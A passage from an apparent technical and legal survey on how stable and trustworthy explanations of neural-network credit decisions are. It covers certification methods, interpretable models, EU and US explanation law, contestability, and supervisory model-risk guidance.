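Training with the higher learning rate worked about as well as training with the gradient penalty, which took roughly four times as long. For the ResNet50, the higher learning rate cut the average change in the gradient's direction from about 35 degrees to 6, and accuracy rose.

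The gain in accuracy may be partly due to a weak baseline. The comparison network scored 77%, while Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network scored 96.3% on the same dataset, which suggests that the comparison network had a poor learning rate. A bank that tunes its learning rate for accuracy may already have much of the benefit. The experiments also cover only small datasets and networks trained from scratch.

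The method can make explanations less stable when they are based on the attention weights that a transformer gives its image patches. A function called softmax makes these weights add up to 1. A perturbation can't change them much if they must stay nearly equal, but if they can concentrate on one patch, it might move all the weight from that patch to another, a distance of √2. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the lower the weights' entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) can go, the more they can change. A higher learning rate lowers the minimum entropy because it leads to larger parameters in the attention layers.

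Mehrpanah and colleagues recovered the benefit of the higher learning rate by removing the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, but only with some activation functions. The change also makes existing pretrained transformers unusable, so they present it as a test of their theory rather than a finished solution.

### Certifying that an explanation won't change

None of these training methods guarantees that a particular applicant's explanation will be stable. Such a guarantee has to cover every input within some distance of hers. Interval arithmetic can provide one by tracking the lowest and highest values that each number in the network could take. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses it to bound the input gradient, which takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

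Suppose each risk of the applicant at (1.00, 0.99) could be off by up to 0.01. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.01 and 0.03. In the original network, the ReLU could be on or off, so the gradient for debts could be anything from 0 to 1 and the bound is useless. In a network trained with softplus at β = 10, the gradient for debts must lie between 0.475 and 0.574, so the bank could certify that both risks matter about equally. In deep networks, the intervals widen from layer to layer because the method allows for combinations of extreme values that can't occur together.

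Exact verification avoids this looseness but is much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that even checking whether a network's label stays the same over a set of inputs is NP-hard in general. Verification software has improved quickly in recent years, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses it to prove bounds on exact Shapley values. These bounds remove doubt about the sampling error for one applicant, but a similar applicant's values could still be very different.

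For large image networks, most certificates rely on random noise. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, first reduce a saliency map to two categories, the top K% of pixels and the rest. They repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image. If a pixel falls in the same category in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies, with high statistical confidence, its category can't change for any perturbation shorter than

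$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise the method abstains. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.10. The largest radius they report is 0.22.

These radii are very small. The images have 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, or 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about a fifteenth of a step. Ghorbani and colleagues' invisible attacks changed each value by up to 8 steps, so they were up to about 120 times as long. The certificate does cover a change of 25 steps if only one value changes.

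Larger radii need more noise or a higher τ, and a higher τ needs more samples. At τ = 0.95, the method certified nothing with 100 samples. Even a pixel that kept its category in all 100 could not be certified, because a pixel with a true rate of exactly 95% would do the same 0.6% of the time, and the permitted error was 0.1%. Each sample requires a new explanation, which takes 6,000 runs of the network for RISE, so certifying one image with 100 samples takes 600,000 runs. Anani and colleagues evaluated 100 images.

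At the level of input pixels, the method could certify almost nothing for integrated gradients and most other gradient-based maps. RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. When Anani and colleagues computed the gradient at a convolutional network's last layer instead, nearly every pixel was certified, but the maps were almost constant grids that located objects no better than chance.

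The guarantee also covers only the smoothed two-category map, not the original method's map, so the network may be as irregular as before. This matters less if smoothing does little harm to the map. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) averages integrated gradients over a ball around the image. After a small change to the image, the new ball mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how much the average can change. On 5,000 ImageNet examples, smoothing barely changed a score for locating the right object, from 0.402 to 0.409.

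In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of certificate, which covers whether the prediction stays the same when more features are added to those in the explanation. In one example, a network recognised a sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but switched to "coral reef" when three more were added. An older method can certify that no added features will change the prediction, but only for a version of the classifier that averages over randomly masked inputs. With three-quarters of the features masked on average, the guarantee covers at most 2 extra patches out of 196, and accuracy falls.

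Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often random additions preserve the prediction. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or 185 for a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The network needs no smoothing, but the result is only a rate. A rare harmful combination can escape every sample.

Certificates add the least computation when the model already averages over many versions of its input. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains text classifiers that take a vote over 10,000 random selections of words, each missing 80% of the words. It can guarantee that its explanation will expose some of the words that an attacker changed. Computing the explanation and guarantee adds less than half a second. The voting makes the model itself more regular, but each prediction requires thousands of runs.

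Testing predictions more thoroughly is not a reliable substitute for these methods, because it can miss differences between networks' gradients. Suppose every applicant in the test data left one field of the form blank. One network ignores the field and another gives it a large weight. Both give every test applicant the same score, but their gradients differ. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) uses this construction to prove that accuracy and other measures based on those scores can't reveal the difference. The paper also counts certified robustness among the measures that fail, which goes too far, because a robustness certificate covers nearby forms with the field filled in and so could reveal the second network's large weight.

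### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that none of these repairs should be necessary for high-stakes decisions. She points out that an explanation that matched a network perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the people affected can't tell which. This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which imitate the network with a simple model. A gradient isn't meant to replace the network, and it can give the slope of the network's output exactly.

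Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. On carefully prepared tables of meaningful features, such as credit or criminal records, Rudin finds that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may use more than a hundred items of information. Model multiplicity may explain this. If very many models fit the data about equally well, some are likely to be simple.

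Medical data support this, though the loss in accuracy depended on the choice of readable model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with a sum of curves, one for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the sum of curves scored 0.86, a random forest 0.85 and logistic regression 0.84. For hospital readmissions, logistic regression fell further behind, scoring 0.75 against 0.78 for the sum of curves.

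A readable model loses accuracy when its form doesn't suit the problem, as the bank's rule shows. If both risks are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the best linear scorecard makes the wrong decision for 16% of applicants, because it can't represent "the larger of the two". The sentence "refuse if either risk is above 0.8" is just as easy to read and makes no mistakes. With unfamiliar data, somebody has to find a suitable form.

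For images and text, nobody has found a simple, interpretable model that competes with deep networks. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, and a linear classifier gets only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 90.9% for Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network. Rudin instead builds networks that label a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures, so the matches serve as the explanation. For example, a network might match a bird's head to the head of a known species. These networks come close to ordinary ones on some tasks. But the layers that decide which parts are alike are still deep and unreadable, so a small perturbation might change the match for no visible reason.

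A readable model can still be irregular. A decision tree can treat two nearly identical applicants differently, and retraining it on correlated features can change its rules. The bank's rule has the same sharp border as the ReLU network that computes it, but the applicant at (1.00, 0.99) can read the rule and see that both her risks have to come down to 0.80.

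## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A bank whose rule is "refuse if either risk is above 0.8" can explain a refusal by quoting the rule. Laws in the European Union and the United States may also require an explanation from a bank that uses a deep network. These laws describe what the applicant should be able to understand or do, but don't prescribe SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method. An explanation that is stable enough for one of those purposes can be useless for another.

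### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to the data that organisations hold about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in, at least, decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 22, the person can usually contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

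Legal scholars argued for years over whether these articles created a right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria classed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it disclosed contradicted the assessment by suggesting that her credit was very good.

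The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the computation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person sees.

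An expert in the Austrian case had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account. The Court did not adopt these disclosures as the standard. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept something simpler, such as telling her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This sounds like a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it.

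The explanation has to cover what the company "actually applied", so a bank that has retrained its network since refusing someone would presumably have to explain the old version. An explanation computed from a smoothed copy of the network would also be questionable, because the copy can refuse people whom the bank approves.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a further rule for credit. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, and a review of the decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

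Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role "in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision taken". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since moved some of the Act's deadlines, including one for regulatory sandboxes that Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) mentions. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 relies on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so a delay to those rules could delay the right to an explanation in practice.

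In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B has long advised that lenders don't have to give any particular number of reasons, but that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or among all applicants.

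These two methods can give different reasons even for a linear model. In the linear loan model, the applicant with $30,000 in income and $30,000 in debts loses 3 points on debts and 2 on income compared with the average applicant, so debts are the main reason. Suppose the people who only just qualified average $45,000 in income and $30,000 in debts. Compared with them, she loses 3 points on income (2 for each $10,000) and none on debts, so income is the only reason.

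### Five reasons for four places

Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant and the explanation software scores five reasons for the refusal. The bank's letter lists the four with the highest scores. The next day, an employee runs the software again and finds that two of the scores have changed by 0.02.

| Reason | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A missed payment | 0.20 | 0.20 |
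| Short credit history | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Default rate in her neighbourhood | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Low income | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The first letter would list her neighbourhood and leave out her income, and the second would do the reverse. By most measures of distance, the explanation has barely changed. The scores add up to 0.95 both times, and income, which the first letter leaves out, makes up 18% of that total, against 19% for the last reason listed. The applicant can't tell from the letter that a difference of only 0.01 determined which reason was included.

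If the scores come from random samples and each has an independent standard error of 0.01, the fourth and fifth reasons swap places in about 24% of runs. Reducing that to 2% takes about eight times as many samples, and more samples don't help if the bank has retrained its network or chosen another baseline. A simpler solution is to list all five reasons and say that they counted about equally. The US commentary discourages long lists but doesn't forbid a fifth reason.

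### Understanding, contesting and changing the decision

For an applicant who only wants to understand the refusal, either letter is a reasonable account of what the network used, as long as it doesn't imply that the fifth reason had no effect. A change of baseline is more confusing, because the same income can then count against her instead of in her favour. The bank can prevent this by stating the comparison, as in "your income is below that of our average applicant".

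Missing reasons do more harm if she wants to contest the decision. Of the five, she would probably most want to dispute the neighbourhood's default rate, since it describes other people's behaviour. If it drops to fifth place, she may never learn that the bank used it. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, the first letter gives her no reason to check it.

An applicant who wants to change the result needs to know how the network will respond to an application she hasn't made yet. A gradient can mislead her if it reflects only one of two risks when she has to lower both. The network may also have been retrained by the time she reapplies, and may respond differently.

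*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports a small experiment on the German Credit data that gives an idea of how much a change of model can matter. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical person using boosted trees still worked on a logistic regression that had made the same decision about that person. Two versions of the same network would probably agree more often than two different types of model. A bank could avoid the problem by promising to honour its counterfactual for a year, even if the network changes.

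### When the bank and the applicant have opposed interests

So far the bank's explanations have varied by accident, but Bordt and colleagues consider a bank that would rather not have its decisions challenged. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation want different things. A developer who gets four different explanations can compare them and learn from each, while an applicant gets only the one that the bank selects.

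Reputation often discourages people from choosing the most convenient explanation. Someone who explains decisions to the same colleagues for years loses their trust if the explanations turn out to be wrong. But an applicant turned down by a bank may deal with it only once and usually can't check what it tells her, so the bank risks little by giving the most convenient explanation.

The bank could influence the explanation in four ways without stating anything false:

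- It could choose the method. For one person in a set of US income data, SHAP gave a high score to the first of 12 features, while an attribution based on counterfactuals gave the ninth feature the most weight.
- It could choose the settings, such as LIME's kernel width or the measure of distance for a counterfactual. For each person in German Credit, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals.
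- It could choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could be quite different even where they agreed. On breast cancer data, linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, and the random forest had none.
- It could choose the reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of everyone moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.

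In the example of the five reasons, a bank that didn't want to discuss neighbourhoods would only need to find a defensible setting that ranked the neighbourhood fifth. Nobody could prove the setting wrong, because there is no single correct attribution to compare its result with. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that.

A regulator could easily remove some of this freedom by making banks choose the explanation method, settings and reference data before they see any applications, and use them for every applicant. The bank would still choose the model, and it would be hard to object to an accurate model just because another accurate model gives different explanations. The experiments use small tables of data and mostly decision trees or linear models. They show that the freedom exists even in simple cases, but they don't measure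 how often banks exploit it.

An outside examiner who can submit test applications could check whether the explanations match the network's behaviour. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should instead ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for different groups. This is good advice for an examiner with enough time and data, but an applicant with one letter can't follow it. Where society isn't willing to leave a bank any discretion, Bordt and colleagues suggest requiring interpretable models and forbidding black-box ones, though they know of no research on how interpretable models fare when the parties' interests are opposed.

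### Evidence that can overturn a decision

A bank loses money when it refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, so it shares the applicant's interest in correcting that mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what an applicant would have to show to establish that the bank was wrong.

Contesting a decision is different from seeking recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to know what to improve, while one who contests the refusal believes she should have been given the loan.

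Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with features x, and let p̂ be the model's estimate of it. The bank lends if the estimate is above a threshold τ, and works from recorded features x̃ that may contain errors. The bank's decision and the correct decision are then

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = 1 \ \text{ if }\ \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau, \qquad d(x) = 1 \ \text{ if }\ p(x) > \tau,$$

where 1 means that the bank lends and any other case is a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable if the two differ. They call it normatively contestable if the decision doesn't match what the person would in fact have done, such as a refusal of someone who would have repaid. The first kind of mistake breaks the bank's own standard of acceptable risk. The second can happen even with perfect estimates, since some people with a 70% chance of repaying do repay.

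People often look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense, but a fault found this way may not have affected the decision. Suppose that, according to LIME, a higher income would lower the applicant's chances. The bank's model might put her probability of repayment at 0.70 with an income of $30,000 and 0.68 with $31,000. If repayment becomes more likely as income rises, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two incomes. But if the true probabilities are 0.70 and 0.71, and the bank requires at least 0.80, the refusal was still correct.

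A counterfactual leaves a similar doubt. It may show that the bank would approve someone almost identical to the applicant it refused. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Nearly identical applicants also don't always deserve the same decision, since a lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that LIME, counterfactuals and anchors, even when combined with correct intuitions about who should be treated alike, reveal only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. Most models are wrong somewhere, so this gives the bank little reason to change its decision.

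These proofs would hold even if the explanations were perfectly stable, so a better algorithm for LIME would not solve the problem. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence.

#### Wrong data

The simplest evidence is an error in the applicant's record. Suppose the applicant in the linear loan model can prove she owes only $10,000, not the $30,000 the bank recorded. With the correct figure, her score rises from −2 to 4 and the bank should lend. If the bank trusts its model, it can't easily defend the refusal.

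To find such an error, she needs the data that the bank used and a way to run the model on corrected values. Neither involves an attribution, so neither changes with the random seed or the baseline. A complete list of her data is also safer than a list of main reasons, which might omit the incorrect entry.

#### Equally good models that disagree

A bank could train many networks by the same procedure and count how many would have approved her. Suppose 70 out of 100 refuse and 30 approve. If refusing is correct, 30% of the networks are wrong, and if approving is correct, 70% are. A network drawn at random from this procedure is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least 30%. In general,

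$$\Pr(\text{wrong decision}) \ \ge\ \min\big\{\Pr(\hat d = 1),\ \Pr(\hat d = 0)\big\},$$

provided that her recorded data are correct.

This lets an applicant use the variation between training runs as evidence, although the same variation makes explanations harder to trust. The result is the error rate of the training procedure for this applicant, which is easy to mistake for the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse, the bank's network was right about her however many others disagreed. The bound can also miss mistakes, since 100 networks trained on the same flawed data may all be wrong.

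A bank could also produce agreement by training a hundred nearly identical networks. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want banks to draw the networks at random from all plausible, high-performing ones, without looking at the applicant's data. Each network would also have to meet the bank's standards for fairness and accountability, which would add to the cost.

#### Information that the model never used

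A decision that is reasonable based on the information the system used can still be wrong in light of other evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers an accusation of cheating with notes and early drafts that the detection software did not use. Similarly, a loan applicant might show the bank a signed contract for a better-paid job.

A theorem shows that using more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the bank makes the best possible use of it. In practice, the bank has no model that includes job contracts, so an employee has to judge how much weight to give one. Applicants will also submit only evidence that helps them, whereas the theorem assumes that the bank has the extra information about everyone. A bank that took every favourable document at face value could make worse decisions.

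Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for checking personal data, which the right of access covers directly, and for submitting new information, which fits the right to express one's point of view. The Court's remark about how changed data would affect the result gives some support for letting people test alternative inputs. The Court didn't mention comparing networks in its judgment, so a right to compare them would require a much broader reading.

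### How much of this the law asks for

Many of the problems with attributions matter less if the law doesn't require attributions. The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for a plain-language account of the procedure, principles and data used, not a causal account of what happened inside a network. Bordt and colleagues read an early draft of the AI Act in much the same way. They also cite legal scholars who think the GDPR is mainly about whether an organisation can justify a decision. A bank might justify using debts by showing that people with large debts repay less often, without tracing the network's computation.

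However, a general description of the procedure would not be enough. The Court said that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, and that the right to an explanation covers the result as well as the mechanism. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave her data equal weight, but she still couldn't see why the firm had rated her as it did. A bank that wrote "a neural network assessed your application using ten items of information" would probably fail for the same reason.

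Legal experts don't seem to think any existing method solves this problem. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several kinds of technical explanation and could not conclude that any of the explanations complied with the GDPR. The scholars judged the explanations largely by whether they helped people exercise their rights. *Explainable AI for the EU Right to Explanation*, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026), found that research meant to connect the law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The review describes the Court's standard as information that is useful, relevant, important and easy to understand. Tests of stability and faithfulness don't directly measure any of these qualities.

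*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that a right to an explanation is inherently misleading because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. That objection is strongest when a bank presents an attribution as if it were a reason a loan officer might give, and weaker when the bank only states facts that someone can check.

A verified counterfactual is one such fact. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her with debts of $15,000, anyone with access to the network can enter that figure and check the statement. The result doesn't depend on a baseline, a kernel width or random samples. The theorems of Günther and colleagues limit only what people can infer from the counterfactual about other applications.

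The bank still chooses which counterfactual to report, and might choose one about debts over one about the neighbourhood. The counterfactual also doesn't show whether the original refusal was right. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that errors sometimes originate outside the model's internal logic, such as when the bank has recorded the wrong debts. A useful letter would therefore include the applicant's data, a way to correct them, and several counterfactuals selected by a fixed procedure.

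Such a letter could tell the applicant with risks of 1.00 for debts and 0.99 for late payments that the bank refuses applications scoring above 0.80, that hers scored 1.00, and that the network approves an application with both risks at 0.80. An auditor could confirm all three statements by running the network twice.

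## Explanations used by supervisors and auditors to check a model

An auditor can confirm what a bank told one refused applicant by running the network twice, but a supervisor has to judge whether the bank should rely on the network for all applicants, including future ones. In finance, most of that judgement comes under model risk management, the rules and practices by which a firm validates, documents and monitors its models. A validator, usually a bank employee who did not build the network, checks it first, and the supervisor can then review the validator's work.

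A validator can question a linear scorecard line by line, for example by asking why income has a weight of 2. A deep network can't be checked this way, so banks often offer explanations instead. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which UK financial firms used SHAP and other measures of feature importance more than any other explanation method. Their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, *Managing explanations*, examines whether supervisors can rely on such methods.

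### Five limitations and a proposed waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of model explanations. An explanation may not match how the model reached its decision. It may change drastically after a small change to the input, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible.

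Their entry on instability covers only changes to the input. A bank that tested only for these would miss disagreements between explanations that come from random sampling, the choice of baseline and retraining. The first limitation is also hard to test because there is no accepted measure, and infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that nobody can "conclusively attribute the model output to combinations of the data input" in a deep network, because thousands of parameters interact non-linearly. That is right if attribution means dividing up the score in the one correct way, but it is also true of the rule "refuse if either risk is above 0.8". When both risks are 1.00, there is no single correct way to divide the refusal between them, yet anyone can understand the rule and predict its result. A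 supervisor can't predict a deep network's output this way, but can recover part of that ability by having someone run the network on chosen inputs.

The paper proposes conditions under which banks could use deep networks. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under quite different conditions. A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard if the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the gap in explainability is limited. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions.

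These stability tests check the model's outputs. The bank's network would pass them for the two applicants at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), because both score 1.00, even though their gradients point to different risks. A supervisor who granted a waiver but still read the bank's explanations would need a separate stability test for the explanations.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that help to set capital, the funds a bank must have available to absorb losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of lending, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard formulas.

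Suppose the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion. At a minimum of 8%, the bank would need $4.8 billion of capital based on its models alone. The present floor raises that to $5.8 billion, and a floor of 85% would raise it to $6.8 billion. A floor works even if no one understands the network. But it protects only against estimates that are too low overall, so it doesn't help an applicant who is refused by mistake.

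### What the rules ask for

The paper's account of national rules is already out of date for the United States. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's own handbook on the subject. The handbook required a bank with a hard-to-evaluate model to determine whether the model's level of explainability suited its use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited this requirement as an example for other regulators.

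The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions interpretability once. The agencies suggest that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank could therefore support a deep network with SHAP values, a simpler benchmark model, or both. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what later happened.

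The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, such as a network that scores loan applications.

Later in the year, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners on generative systems and agents. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance, by contrast, treats complexity itself as a source of risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that under rules of that kind, a model that nobody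 can explain gets a higher risk rating, so the demand for explanations is greatest where they are hardest to give.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, sets the rules for banks' models. Its SS1/23 principles apply only to firms with approval to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023). Under these principles, a lack of explainability counts towards a model's complexity, and firms must understand a model's limitations and explain them to its users. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) slightly extended the use of the principles, so since 16 April 2026 the same firms have also been expected to judge their management of stress-test models against SS1/23.

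In October 2025, the PRA (2025) discussed with 21 firms how to apply the principles to AI. Explainability was on the agenda, according to a Bank of England text reposted by regalert.today. At separate Bank of England roundtables, most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

Canada's *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, from 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, the owner of an AI model should consider, before using it, how much explainability it needs and whether a "black box" calls for alternative controls. The requirements may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers.

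During the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, firms asked how to handle black-box models from outside suppliers. The letter published with the guideline makes no exception for such models and gives no special treatment where a supplier refuses to share documentation. This could affect many firms, since half of the respondents to the UK survey only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires firms to treat a supplier's model as unfit for use if they don't fully understand it.

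The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more specific about methods. In its 2025 paper, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, insurers could allow a complex system only if it is used with a tool such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the tool's limitations. If the risks are high or the tools inadequate, they could consider a simpler model. They could also use the complex model in the background to challenge a traditional one.

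The insurance supervisors also give the example of telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Such percentages can hide whether a factor helped or hurt the customer, and what she was compared with. In the linear loan model, the applicant with $30,000 in income and $30,000 in debts has contributions of −2 and −3 relative to the average applicant, or 40% and 60% of the total. Relative to someone with no income and no debts, they are +6 and −9, which is again 40% and 60%. Income has a "40% impact" in both comparisons, although it counts against her in the first and for her in the second.

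*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper for the same institute, suggested that supervisors give guidance on how to choose explanation methods and assess their effectiveness. The 2026 US guidance doesn't cover this, so American banks have to decide for themselves whether an explanation is good enough.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Crisanto and colleagues identify credit and insurance underwriting as the finance-specific uses in this class. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where applicable, its ability to give information that helps explain its output.

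Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to override the output or stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A bank that builds and uses its own network has the duties of both provider and user. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the duties for high-risk systems covered both articles.

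Neither article requires a post-hoc explanation or a level of stability. But if a bank gives its loan officers SHAP values as an interpretation tool, the officers need to know how often a second run would change the top reasons. Otherwise, the explanation might make automation bias worse. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's weights were less able to correct its large mistakes, even though the weights were accurate.

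### Checking explanations from the outside

A supervisor can ask for access to a bank's neural network, but a consumer group usually can't. It could still collect letters from many applicants and look for contradictions. Suppose one letter says the bank refuses nearly everyone with debts above $25,000. If most of the other applicants with such debts got loans, the explanation is wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many letters this kind of check needs in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.

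They treat a local explanation as a region R_x around the applicant and a simple rule g_x that should reproduce the network's decisions f within it. Anchors state both. A gradient or LIME implies a linear rule for some neighbourhood, usually without saying how large it is. The auditor gets a random sample of applications with their decisions and explanations, and can't choose which ones. The error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

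$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\big(g_x(x') \ne f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big).$$

The auditor wants to know how often this error exceeds some tolerance, such as 10%.

That requires data on other people in the same region. If the region contains a share λ of all applicants, a sample of n letters includes about nλ from that region. Measuring an error rate of about 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes around 100 people, so n has to be about 100/λ. The auditor therefore needs about 10,000 letters if each region contains 1% of applicants, and about 100 million if each contains one in a million.

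An auditor might hope to get by with less by pooling weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this can't help much in the worst case. Let ε be the permitted error in the auditor's estimate and λ the share of applicants in the smallest region. For every auditing method, there is some network with some set of explanations for which the method fails at least a third of the time if

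$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also describe a method that is very likely to succeed with a number of letters roughly proportional to 1/λ. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on how small the regions are.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the applicants lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the network gives those on the middle sphere a different decision from everyone else. A flat boundary fits a curved surface only over a short distance, so a linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all applicants.

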